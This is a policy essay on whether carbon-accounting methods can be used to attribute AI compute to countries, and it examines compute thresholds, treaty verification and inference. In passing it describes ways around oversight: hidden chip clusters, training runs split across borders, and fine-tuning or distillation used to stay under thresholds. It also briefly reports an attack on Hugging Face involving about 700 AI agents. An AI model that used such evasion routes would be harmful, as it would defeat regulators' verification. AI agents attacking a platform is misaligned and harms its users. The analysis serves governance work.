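# Where the carbon accounting analogy fails for attributing AI compute

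## What carbon accounts do and what a compute account would be for

Carbon accounting measures greenhouse gas emissions and assigns them to countries, companies or products. Governments have done it since the 1990s, because a national climate target means little unless it is clear which emissions count towards it. No comparable system exists for compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Compute resembles emissions in a few ways: it comes from large physical plants, engineers can measure it, and its effects cross borders. Several writers have therefore suggested climate policy as a model for governing it. Governments that wanted to limit compute, inspect it or share its costs would first need something like a national inventory, which would require them to decide which compute belongs to which country.

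Suppose a data centre in Norway holds 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. An American cloud company owns the chips, and a French developer rents all of them to train and then run a chatbot. Most of the chatbot's users live in India, with some in France and Brazil. Four countries have a fair argument for counting the chips in their own accounts. Norway has the building and the power lines, the United States has the company that paid for the chips, France has the company that decides what they are used for, and India has most of the users. If all four counted them, these 10,000 chips would add 40,000 to the world total.

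### How carbon accounts treat a tonne of steel

Carbon accountants face this problem with traded goods. Suppose an Indian mill makes a tonne of steel and a German construction firm buys it. *World Steel in Figures 2026* (worldsteel, 2026), published by the steel industry's association, gives a global average of 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of crude steel, with 2.34 tonnes for the blast furnace route and 0.69 tonnes for electric furnaces that melt scrap. Say the Indian mill runs a blast furnace, all 2.34 tonnes arise inside India, and the emissions from shipping are small enough to ignore.

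A territorial account assigns emissions to the country where the gas enters the air, so India's account goes up by 2.34 tonnes and Germany's does not change. This is the official method. The United Nations climate convention requires countries to submit national inventories, and *From production-based to consumption-based national emission inventories* (Peters, 2008) describes their boundary as territorial. *Consumption-Based Accounting* (Heinonen) defines a consumption-based account as one that attributes impacts to the final consumer. Such an account assigns all 2.34 tonnes to Germany. The two methods give the same world total but hold different countries responsible for it.

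That can still change what governments do. Peters notes complaints that the territorial boundary leaves out international transport and may cause carbon leakage, in which emissions move abroad instead of falling. If the German firm had been buying from a German scrap furnace at 0.69 tonnes and then switched to the Indian mill, Germany's territorial emissions would fall by 0.69 tonnes, but global emissions would rise by 1.65 tonnes. A consumption-based account would attribute that increase to Germany, but producing the figure requires tracing the steel through trade statistics.

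The Global Carbon Project's *Data supplement to the Global Carbon Budget 2025* contains both territorial and consumption emissions for individual countries. The European Environment Agency's technical report *European Union CO2 emissions* adds a production perspective, which counts the emissions of a country's resident businesses, including those from their ships and aircraft abroad. Under the GHG Protocol, the usual standard for corporate inventories, a company may count all the emissions of the operations it controls instead of counting each operation's emissions in proportion to its ownership share.

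### Capacity and operations

Climate inventories record only emissions that have already happened, so an idle coal plant adds nothing to them. People often use the word "compute" for both installed capacity, which is what a set of chips could do, and operations performed, which is what the chips actually did. Capacity corresponds to a coal plant's megawatt rating, and operations to the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emitted last year. An idle cluster of AI chips is harder to leave out of a compute account, because its owner could start a large training run on it next week.

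The unit for operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP per second is a speed, so it belongs with capacity. Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to measure capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

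US export rules use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it processes. A November 2026 US rule on rented compute sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 TPP per H100, and dividing by 8 bits gives 2,000 trillion (2 × 10^15) operations per second.

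With that figure, capacity converts into operations:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the 10,000 Norwegian chips run at 40% of their peak speed, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they perform 10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. They would need about 145 days to reach 10^26, a figure that matters below. If the French developer cancelled the contract and nobody else rented the chips, the operations would fall to zero, but the capacity would still be 10,000 H100-equivalents.

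Neither unit measures the carbon footprint of the data centre, which has its own literature. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that answering OpenAI's daily queries takes about 850,000 kilowatt-hours and, at the average emissions of US electricity, releases about 350 tons of carbon dioxide. Running the same queries on Norwegian hydropower would release very little carbon dioxide but take the same number of operations. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) covers the water use, energy use and emissions of data centres that governments in the Global South want for reasons of national autonomy. The host country's territorial inventory already includes such emissions, but no inventory yet includes the computing.

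### The parties, from the host state to the licensing state

The Norwegian case involved five countries, counting Brazil. A real case can involve more, because several companies stand between the data center site and the user, and each may have a different nationality.

The host state is the country where the chips are located. It can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity, and international law supports its authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its territory. The data centre owner has the building, the cooling and the grid connection, but may be a landlord that owns no chips. The chip owner has title to the hardware, but Epoch AI warns that developers and outside investors may jointly own some of the compute it lists under one technology company,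 often through a joint venture, and that a wholly owned cluster may serve as collateral for a loan.

The operator runs the data centre or sells cloud service from it. A second state may have jurisdiction through the operator, since a government can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad (the nationality principle). To estimate how often this matters, Richardson and colleagues collected data up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, and recorded each operator's home country. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, which the researchers use as a proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because they could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. Still, it is enough to show that a large data centre may be subject to US jurisdiction as well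 as the host state's.

The next party after the operator is the tenant, who rents the chips and decides what they compute. The leading AI developers are mostly tenants. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The end user is the person or firm that uses the resulting model.

The developer's ultimate parent and the state that licenses chip exports are also involved, though less directly. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership; the French developer might be a subsidiary of a group in Singapore. The licensing state can attach conditions to hardware long after it has left the factory. The US rule of November 2026 involves both parties, because it requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide enough computing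 power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other countries.

So several governments may have a claim on the same chips, but having a claim doesn't mean having power over them. Richardson and colleagues say the outcome depends on enforcement, on whether the company cooperates and on existing agreements between states. Liu and Turobov (2026) reach a similar view in *AI supply chain country report*, from a wider survey of the AI supply chain. They separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov write that "neither connection alone establishes government control."

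### Three rules for attribution

An attribution rule picks one of these parties and assigns the compute to that party's country. A location rule assigns it to the country where the chips are, a benefit rule to the country whose people or firms use what the chips produce, and a control rule to the country with authority over whoever decides what the chips do. Applying the benefit rule to the Norwegian case requires some measure of use; suppose that 60% of the chatbot's requests come from India, 25% from France and 15% from Brazil.

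| Rule | Nearest carbon method | Entry for the 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Territorial account | Norway 10,000 |
| Benefit | Consumption-based account | India 6,000; France 2,500; Brazil 1,500 |
| Control | Control option in company accounts | France 10,000 |

The United States is not in the last column, although an American company bought the chips, because owning hardware that someone else directs does not count as location, use or, on the simplest reading, control. An American official might object that the cloud company can cut off the tenant, or that the export licence gives the US government a say. The official would then be disputing the meaning of control, not the rule itself.

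Control matches carbon accounting less closely than the other two options do. Territorial and consumption-based accounts both assign emissions to a country, while the control option assigns compute to a company. That is enough for the company's own report, but a national compute account also requires identifying the state with authority over the company that makes the decisions. If the French developer does have a parent in Singapore, which state that is would be open to dispute.

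Governments all have to use the same rule, whichever one they choose. Each row of the table adds up to 10,000 because it applies one rule to every country. But if Norway counts by location while France counts by control, the same chips are counted twice. If the two countries swap rules, those chips aren't counted at all, which may suit both if a high figure brings obligations.

### What the account would be for

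CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons a government might want to track compute in its call for compute accounting standards, including fair access to a scarce resource and the risks that may come with larger models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses into visibility (knowing what developers are building), allocation (steering who gets to build what) and enforcement. For a national account, these come down to four jobs, which do not all need the same information.

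Limits on dangerous training demand the most from a compute account. The usual instrument is a threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the standard that has emerged. A regulator needs to know the number of operations in one training run and who can stop it, neither of which the country's annual total would show.

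To check that a tenant is using a cluster as declared, an inspector has to know where the chips are, how many there should be, and which government can authorize entry. An account of installed capacity by location would serve this purpose well, and it would not need to record the nationality of the end users.

An account used for sharing costs or access would instead have to show who uses the output. Countries might pay into a common fund according to how much they get out of AI, or receive computing time because they have too little. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests a version of this, in which revenue from permit auctions could pay for audit capacity and infrastructure in countries that lack them.

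A compute account would also be useful for finding out how much capacity a country has. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that Morgan Stanley analysts expect investors to start comparing countries on access to AI computing resources, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Richardson and colleagues cite a Synergy Research Group figure of 54% for the US share of worldwide compute capacity. The two US figures need not contradict each other, as they come from different methods and probably cover different kinds of data centre, but a minister should check what a figure includes before quoting it.

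In the Norwegian case, an inspector would call Oslo, a regulator worried about a training run would call Paris, and the managers of a common fund would look at India. A single column of national totals probably couldn't serve all three.

### Proposals so far, and the accounts that exist

The writers who recommend climate policy as a model have mostly addressed problems other than attributing compute. Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system to make AI more efficient. Both schemes give companies allowances, so a single regulator could run either one without national accounts, but a cap shared by several countries would need them. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) draws on climate diplomacy instead, and wants the international AI summits to avoid the decades that the UN climate conferences spent on weak or non-binding agreements.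 He adds that nothing in climate policy directly parallels the concentration of advanced compute in a few countries.

As of early December 2026, no intergovernmental account appears to assign quantities of compute to countries. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of verification. The international registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues discussed in 2024 would come closest to an inventory, but it is still a proposal.

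The nearest thing to a compute account comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. In 2023 its report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. The OECD has since developed a method, described in *The geography of AI compute*, in which researchers check the public websites of nine large cloud providers and record which types of AI chip each provider offers in each "cloud region", a cluster of data centres in one area. A pilot study of six providers found 187 regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD countries had public cloud compute fit for training advanced systems as well as running them. The method shows whether a type of chip is available in a region but not how many there are, so a region with a few hundred chips looks the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves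 out private clusters and government facilities.

Private tallies measure the quantity of compute better, and their compilers have had to choose their own attribution rules. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the developer that uses them, and its ownership data doesn't cover where the chips are located. Dror Poleg's data dashboard adds up the training compute of well-known models by the countries associated with each one, and splits a model's compute equally if it has several countries, so that it is counted once. The three methods would treat the Norwegian data centre differently. The OECD would list it under Norway, provided it belongs to a public cloud region, Epoch AI would credit the chips to the American company, and Poleg would assign the training run to France.

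## Checking whether the units can be added up

Whichever country the Norwegian chips are attributed to, they are counted as 10,000 H100-equivalents and added to that country's total. The total is useful only if the entries in it are interchangeable. Carbon dioxide emissions clearly meet this condition. Compute meets it for some purposes, but not for training very capable models, the focus of most proposals for compute limits.

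### Why tonnes add up

Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions* that carbon dioxide affects the climate for decades, centuries or more. That is long enough for winds to mix it through the whole atmosphere, so its effect on the climate doesn't depend on where it was emitted. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, finds a near-linear relationship between the total carbon dioxide people have emitted and the warming it causes. Each 1,000 billion tonnes (1,000 Gt) raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 Gt between 1850 and 2019, which implies roughly 1.1°C of warming at the central estimate. The 2.34 tonnes from the Indian steel mill add about a trillionth of a degree, and would add the same if the mill were in Germany.

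The next half degree of warming may do more harm than the last, because the IPCC says that high-impact outcomes become more probable as the planet warms and that abrupt changes, such as much faster melting in Antarctica, cannot be ruled out. The damage is also uneven. By 2100, sea-level extremes that used to occur once a century are expected to occur at least once a year at more than half of the world's tide gauges, which matters far more to a low-lying coastal country than to a landlocked one.

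A carbon account needs only a weaker condition, which is that damage depends on the sum of emissions and not on who emitted what. If countries emit e1, e2 and so on up to en, then:

damage = D(e1 + e2 + … + en)

Tonnes are interchangeable in the sense that moving a tonne from one country's column to another's leaves the total, and therefore the damage, unchanged. This holds even if the damage function D curves or jumps, and even if each country has its own D for the harm it suffers.

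Accountants convert other greenhouse gases to CO2-equivalent by multiplying the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which compares its warming effect over 100 years with that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains that carbon dioxide has a value of one by definition. Methane's value in the official list is 28, so ten tonnes of methane count as 280 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Under the *Common metrics decision*, the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) take these values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report and will consider whether to update them by 2028. The UNFCCC (2022) noted that the same list applies to reports under the Paris Agreement.

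The conversion to CO2-equivalent is partly a convention. Methane lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere, so much of its warming comes early, and a 100-year average hides that timing. *Guidance on emissions metrics for nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* calls the climate impact of emission pathways in CO2-equivalent ambiguous for this kind of reason. Two countries with equal totals, one emitting mostly methane and the other mostly carbon dioxide, would cause warming with different timing. But methane lasts long enough to spread around the world, so a tonne of methane from one country is still interchangeable with a tonne from another.

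A few pollutants fail the test altogether. Most aerosols, such as soot and sulphate particles, stay in the air for days or weeks. Allan and colleagues say that this is generally too short for them to mix, sometimes even within a region, so their effects depend on where they come from. The same is true of ozone and the gases that form it, such as nitrogen oxides. Aircraft contrails also fail, because whether they form and persist depends on the temperature and humidity of the surrounding air. A world total in tonnes would be a poor measure of the effects of any of these.

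### A hundred small runs and one large one

Chip capacity can be added up. If Norway has 10,000 H100-equivalents and Sweden has 5,000, together they have 15,000. The operations their chips perform can be added up too, but the risk from those operations may not add up.

The French developer could use the 145 days that the Norwegian chips need for 10^26 operations to complete either 100 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, each lasting about 35 hours, or a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Both plans would add the same amount to the annual total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, puts 10^26 at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The first plan would therefore produce a hundred models, each with about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, while the second would produce one model with roughly five times GPT-4's. The developer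 can't combine the hundred models into the large one afterwards.

The difference matters because scaling laws describe the training of a single model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises, and that lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, including dual-use ones such as automated hacking. No similar law connects a country's total compute with what its models can do.

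Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could do almost no arithmetic. Performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that marks answers only as right or wrong can show a leap even when the model is improving steadily. The dispute makes little difference to a compute account, because a hundred models that can't do a task don't add up to one that can.

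In the notation used for carbon, if a country carries out training runs of c1, c2 and so on up to cn operations, the risk is:

risk = R(c1, c2, …, cn)

R can change when the same total is divided into different runs, so no function of the sum alone can replace it.

The effect of a FLOP also changes from year to year as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, there are four doublings in three years, so a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below GPT-4's total, achieved three years earlier. The warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't change nearly as much over three years. Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a unit that adjusts for algorithmic improvements, and consider it a better proxy for risk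 than raw operations but much harder to measure.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Lawmakers have dealt with this by applying compute thresholds to single models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet additional safety and security requirements. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same general threshold later that year in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. If the French developer carried out the hundred small runs, none of the resulting models would reach the European threshold or the 10^26 one, while the single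 large run would use ten times the European threshold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, specify thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Each figure below is the level above which the rule applies.

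| Proposal | Run needs a licence or monitoring | Run banned | Capacity needs a licence or monitoring | Capacity banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

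Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

The proposed thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the 10^26 FLOP run in Norway, as would Scher and colleagues. Aguirre would allow it with a licence, as would Miotti and colleagues. But Miotti and colleagues would ban the Norwegian cluster itself, even if it were idle, because its peak speed is 2 × 10^19 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Only Scher and colleagues would monitor the hundred small runs.

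A threshold on training compute misses some dangerous models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it found tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with leading language models. A hundred small models like these in a hundred laboratories might worry a government more than one large chatbot. A threshold can also miss improvements that developers make after the main training run. Many of these improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and some as much as more than 20 times would.

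Heim and Koessler therefore recommend thresholds only as a first filter. A regulator would use high figures to choose which models to examine, and the examination would determine which safeguards the developer needs. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that models above it are fairly harmless as a reason to raise it.

Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on the downward pressure on a treaty's compute threshold. If dangerous capabilities take less compute each year, the threshold has to fall to keep covering them. Smaller clusters then become important, and inspectors would have trouble finding them. Satellite images reliably reveal a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents because of its cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

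Gaps in the account therefore matter more for compute than for carbon. If the world's inventories missed 5% of carbon dioxide emissions, the estimate of the warming they cause would be about 5% too low. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further tracing would leave about a million, also about 5%, unaccounted for. If those chips were all H100s in one hidden cluster, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours at 40% of peak speed. This is an extreme case, because Koopmanschap and Barten treat a million as a rough upper bound and think even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

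### What counts towards one run

To apply a threshold, a regulator has to decide which operations belong to the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting everything a project spends on the technical work of developing a model. This includes preparing the data, training versions that the developer later discards, and training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one, a technique called distillation. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model that served as a teacher.

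They make two exceptions. Developers need not count the compute behind models and data that others have released for free, because the information is often unavailable and anyone can use the resource. Regulators might still count a developer's own recent releases, say from the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and leave its compute out of the total. Developers may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, if they can show auditors that the work doesn't make the model more capable.

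Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that scaling laws rest on pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that remeasuring a model each time someone adapts it would be impractical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends leaving out discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. The EU's method is closer to that of Casper and colleagues, since it adds up all the compute used to improve a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

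Suppose the French developer's project looks like this (the figures are only an illustration):

| Activity | Compute used (10^25 FLOP) | Pre-training only | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Discarded versions | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Training after the main run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work done only for safety | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
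| Total | 13 | 7 | 12.5 |

The model is well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by one method and 25% above it by the other. If the teacher were an open model that another company had released for free, the second total would fall to 9.5 and the model would be below the threshold by both methods.

A territorial climate inventory doesn't need this boundary. If the Indian mill ruins a batch of steel and starts again, the emissions from both batches count toward India's total, and nobody has to decide which finished beam they belong to. Someone calculating the carbon footprint of a single beam would have to decide, and a regulator applying a compute threshold faces the same kind of decision. A project may also span several countries. If the developer trained its discarded early versions in Canada and the teacher in Japan, neither the Norwegian nor the French territorial account would contain the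 whole project.

Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that benefits several later models. They would allow reasonable estimates but require an itemised report for auditors, with reasons for each exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer could lower its compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it by machine. Their approach requires more paperwork than counting pre-training alone. But the claim that later training uses little compute dates from 2024 and has held up poorly. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, at the scale of pre-training. The broader count now seems the safer choice for a threshold.

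### Dividing one run among its hosts

Even with an agreed boundary, a run may use chips in several countries. Suppose a run needs 8 units of capacity at the same time to finish by its deadline, and data centres in Norway, Canada and Japan offer 5, 3 and 2 units. An account based on capacity would attribute 50% of the run to Norway, 30% to Canada and 20% to Japan. Yet Norway and Canada could meet the deadline without Japan, and neither could meet it with only Japan's help.

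The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a method for dividing a joint result according to what each party contributes. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, measures how much the result improves when each one joins, and averages that improvement over every possible order. If v is the value of what a group can achieve and there are n parties, then the share of party i is:

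share of i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(i and those before it) − v(those before it)]

A group's value, v, is 1 if it has at least 8 units and 0 otherwise. Three countries can join the group in six orders, and in each order exactly one of them brings the total to at least 8.

| Order of joining | Running total of units | Country that makes the run possible |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Canada, Japan | 5, 8, 10 | Canada |
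| Norway, Japan, Canada | 5, 7, 10 | Canada |
| Canada, Norway, Japan | 3, 8, 10 | Norway |
| Canada, Japan, Norway | 3, 5, 10 | Norway |
| Japan, Norway, Canada | 2, 7, 10 | Canada |
| Japan, Canada, Norway | 2, 5, 10 | Norway |

Norway and Canada each make the run possible in three of the six orders, and Japan never does. Norway and Canada therefore each have a share of 1/2, and Japan has a share of 0.

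If Norway, Canada and Japan had emitted 5, 3 and 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the method would have given them 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, the same as the ordinary inventory. Each country's average contribution would equal its own emissions, because it would add the same amount whether it joined first or last. The two methods differ for the training run because the run has no value until it reaches 8 units.

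The shares can also change abruptly. If Japan offered 3 units instead of 2, it could replace Canada. Norway's share would rise to 2/3, and Canada and Japan would get 1/6 each. Canada would lose two thirds of its share because a data centre in Japan had grown, even though Canada's own compute hadn't changed. That would be hard to explain in an annual report, so officials would probably prefer the simple percentages.

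In the original example, Norway and Canada each hold a veto. Either government could stop the run by cutting off the power, which is a good reason to record where the chips are. But a host has a veto only if the developer can't find capacity elsewhere and can't wait. Norway's 5 units could do the whole job alone in 1.6 times as long, so without a deadline Canada could only delay the run. The developer has a veto too. If the calculation includes it as a fourth party whose agreement is necessary, Norway, Canada and the developer each get 1/3. The example supports counting by location only to the extent that the hosts are hard to replace, and it doesn't show that they matter more than the company that ordered the run.

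### Inference, copies and distant sites

One objection is that all this depends on large pre-training runs, while AI companies now use much of their compute in other ways. Caputo (2025) raised a version of this objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller returns. Companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which perform more operations while working on an answer. A law that counts only training compute may miss a capability that comes from inference, even if pre-training has not reached a limit, because a developer could stay below a threshold by shifting operations from training to inference.

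Inference already uses a very large amount of compute. Bornstein and Bedi assume that a typical query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 2.5 billion queries a day, OpenAI would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP daily, as much as two of the small training runs in Norway. That is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which they round to 10^27, and they say the largest training runs are approaching the same figure. The estimate is rough because many models use only some of their parameters for each word, which would lower it, and reasoning models write much longer answers, which would raise it.

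Some harms from inference do add up much as tonnes do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that more inference compute lets an attacker run more copies of a model at once, for instance to flood a website with traffic or write personalised disinformation. Under the same assumptions, the Norwegian cluster could answer about 10,000 queries a second, and a second cluster of the same size would double the number of fake messages. The number of copies also mattered in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents, according to the research organisation METR. For such harms, a country's total inference capacity indicates how much harm is possible, though not how much is taking place.

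Repeated attempts fall between the two patterns. A user can give a model the same problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Small amounts of compute therefore combine, but with diminishing returns, since a second hundred attempts raises the chance only to about 87%. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help, and the user needs a better model.

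National totals can also miss a large training run that is split across countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out such a run. Three of these sites in three countries would have 15,000 chips. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed and lost no time to slow connections, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. Each country would record about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the American threshold. The operations can still be added up, but a regulator has to total them by training run across borders, while a national account totals them only by country.

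Public examples of training over ordinary internet connections have been far smaller. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, based on about a trillion training tokens and the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. This shows that the method works, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a government or a large company could do two years later.

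Whether chips can contribute to the same run also depends on how they are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible restriction that gives groups of, for example, 128 chips fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that joint training requires. If the Norwegian operator divided its 10,000 chips this way, the data centre would still count as 10,000 H100-equivalents in a capacity account. It could serve as many users as before, but it would be very inefficient at training one large model. A useful compute account would need to record connections as well as chips, and a carbon inventory has no equivalent to these connections.

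### Energy use

If the account is meant to limit energy use, most of these problems disappear. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the Norwegian cluster would use about 35 million kilowatt-hours in 145 days, whether it carried out one large run or a hundred small ones, and a kilowatt-hour saved would count the same in either plan.

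Bornstein and Bedi rely on this when they propose cap-and-trade for inference. Each large company would receive free allowances of electric power, calculated by multiplying its number of operations by a benchmark for the power each operation should need and by an adjustment factor for that company. Suppose two companies perform the same number of operations and receive 40 megawatts each. The more efficient one needs only 35 and sells the remaining 5 to the other, which needs 45. Their combined use is still 80 megawatts, so nobody else has a reason to object to the sale.

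They also model how a company would react. If a FLOP costs a to perform and an allowance for it costs b, the company's optimal compute use falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. With k equal to 1, an allowance price three times the running cost would cut use by half. However, the model treats each company's allowances as fixed, while the proposal gives more allowances to companies that perform more operations. This would weaken the incentive to cut back, and total energy use could still grow unless the government kept tightening the benchmark.

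The same kind of market would be a poor way to limit dangerous training. Suppose 100 companies each received a permit for 10^24 FLOP of training, and one of them bought the other 99 permits. The total would still be within the cap of 10^26 FLOP, but the buyer could now use all of it to train a single model.

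## Classifying what the compute is used for

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a hospital boiler or a casino boiler. National inventories sort emissions by sector, which helps governments decide where to cut, but misclassifying emissions would not change the total. The effects of AI compute, however, depend on what it is used for. With no change to the hardware, the 10,000 Norwegian H100s could recommend videos this week, screen molecules for a drug company next week and then spend five months training a model that helps people break into computer networks. The chips are therefore dual-use, meaning they can be used for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

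Designers of an account meant to track risk have to decide how to treat different uses of compute, which they could ignore if they were measuring only electricity use or installed capacity. They have four options: count all capacity regardless of use, count only large training runs that developers declare, exempt certain uses by name, or weight each unit of compute by its risk.

### Counting everything, counting large runs and exempting uses

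Counting all capacity is the easiest option to check, because an inspector only has to count chips and nobody gains by lying about what the chips do. The count is also a partial measure of potential, since a cluster that recommends videos could switch to training. But suppose Norway's 10,000 chips recommend videos while Sweden's 5,000 train a hacking model. The account would show Norway as twice the risk. Policies that ignore purpose have the same problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that US export controls on high-end chips affect benign uses in more than a dozen countries along with the military uses they target.

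Counting only large declared runs would leave out video recommendations and most drug research, and only a few companies would have to do the paperwork. However, it relies on those companies to declare their runs honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. Developers can also legally stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data), transferring abilities from a larger model, or enlarging a model after its initial training.

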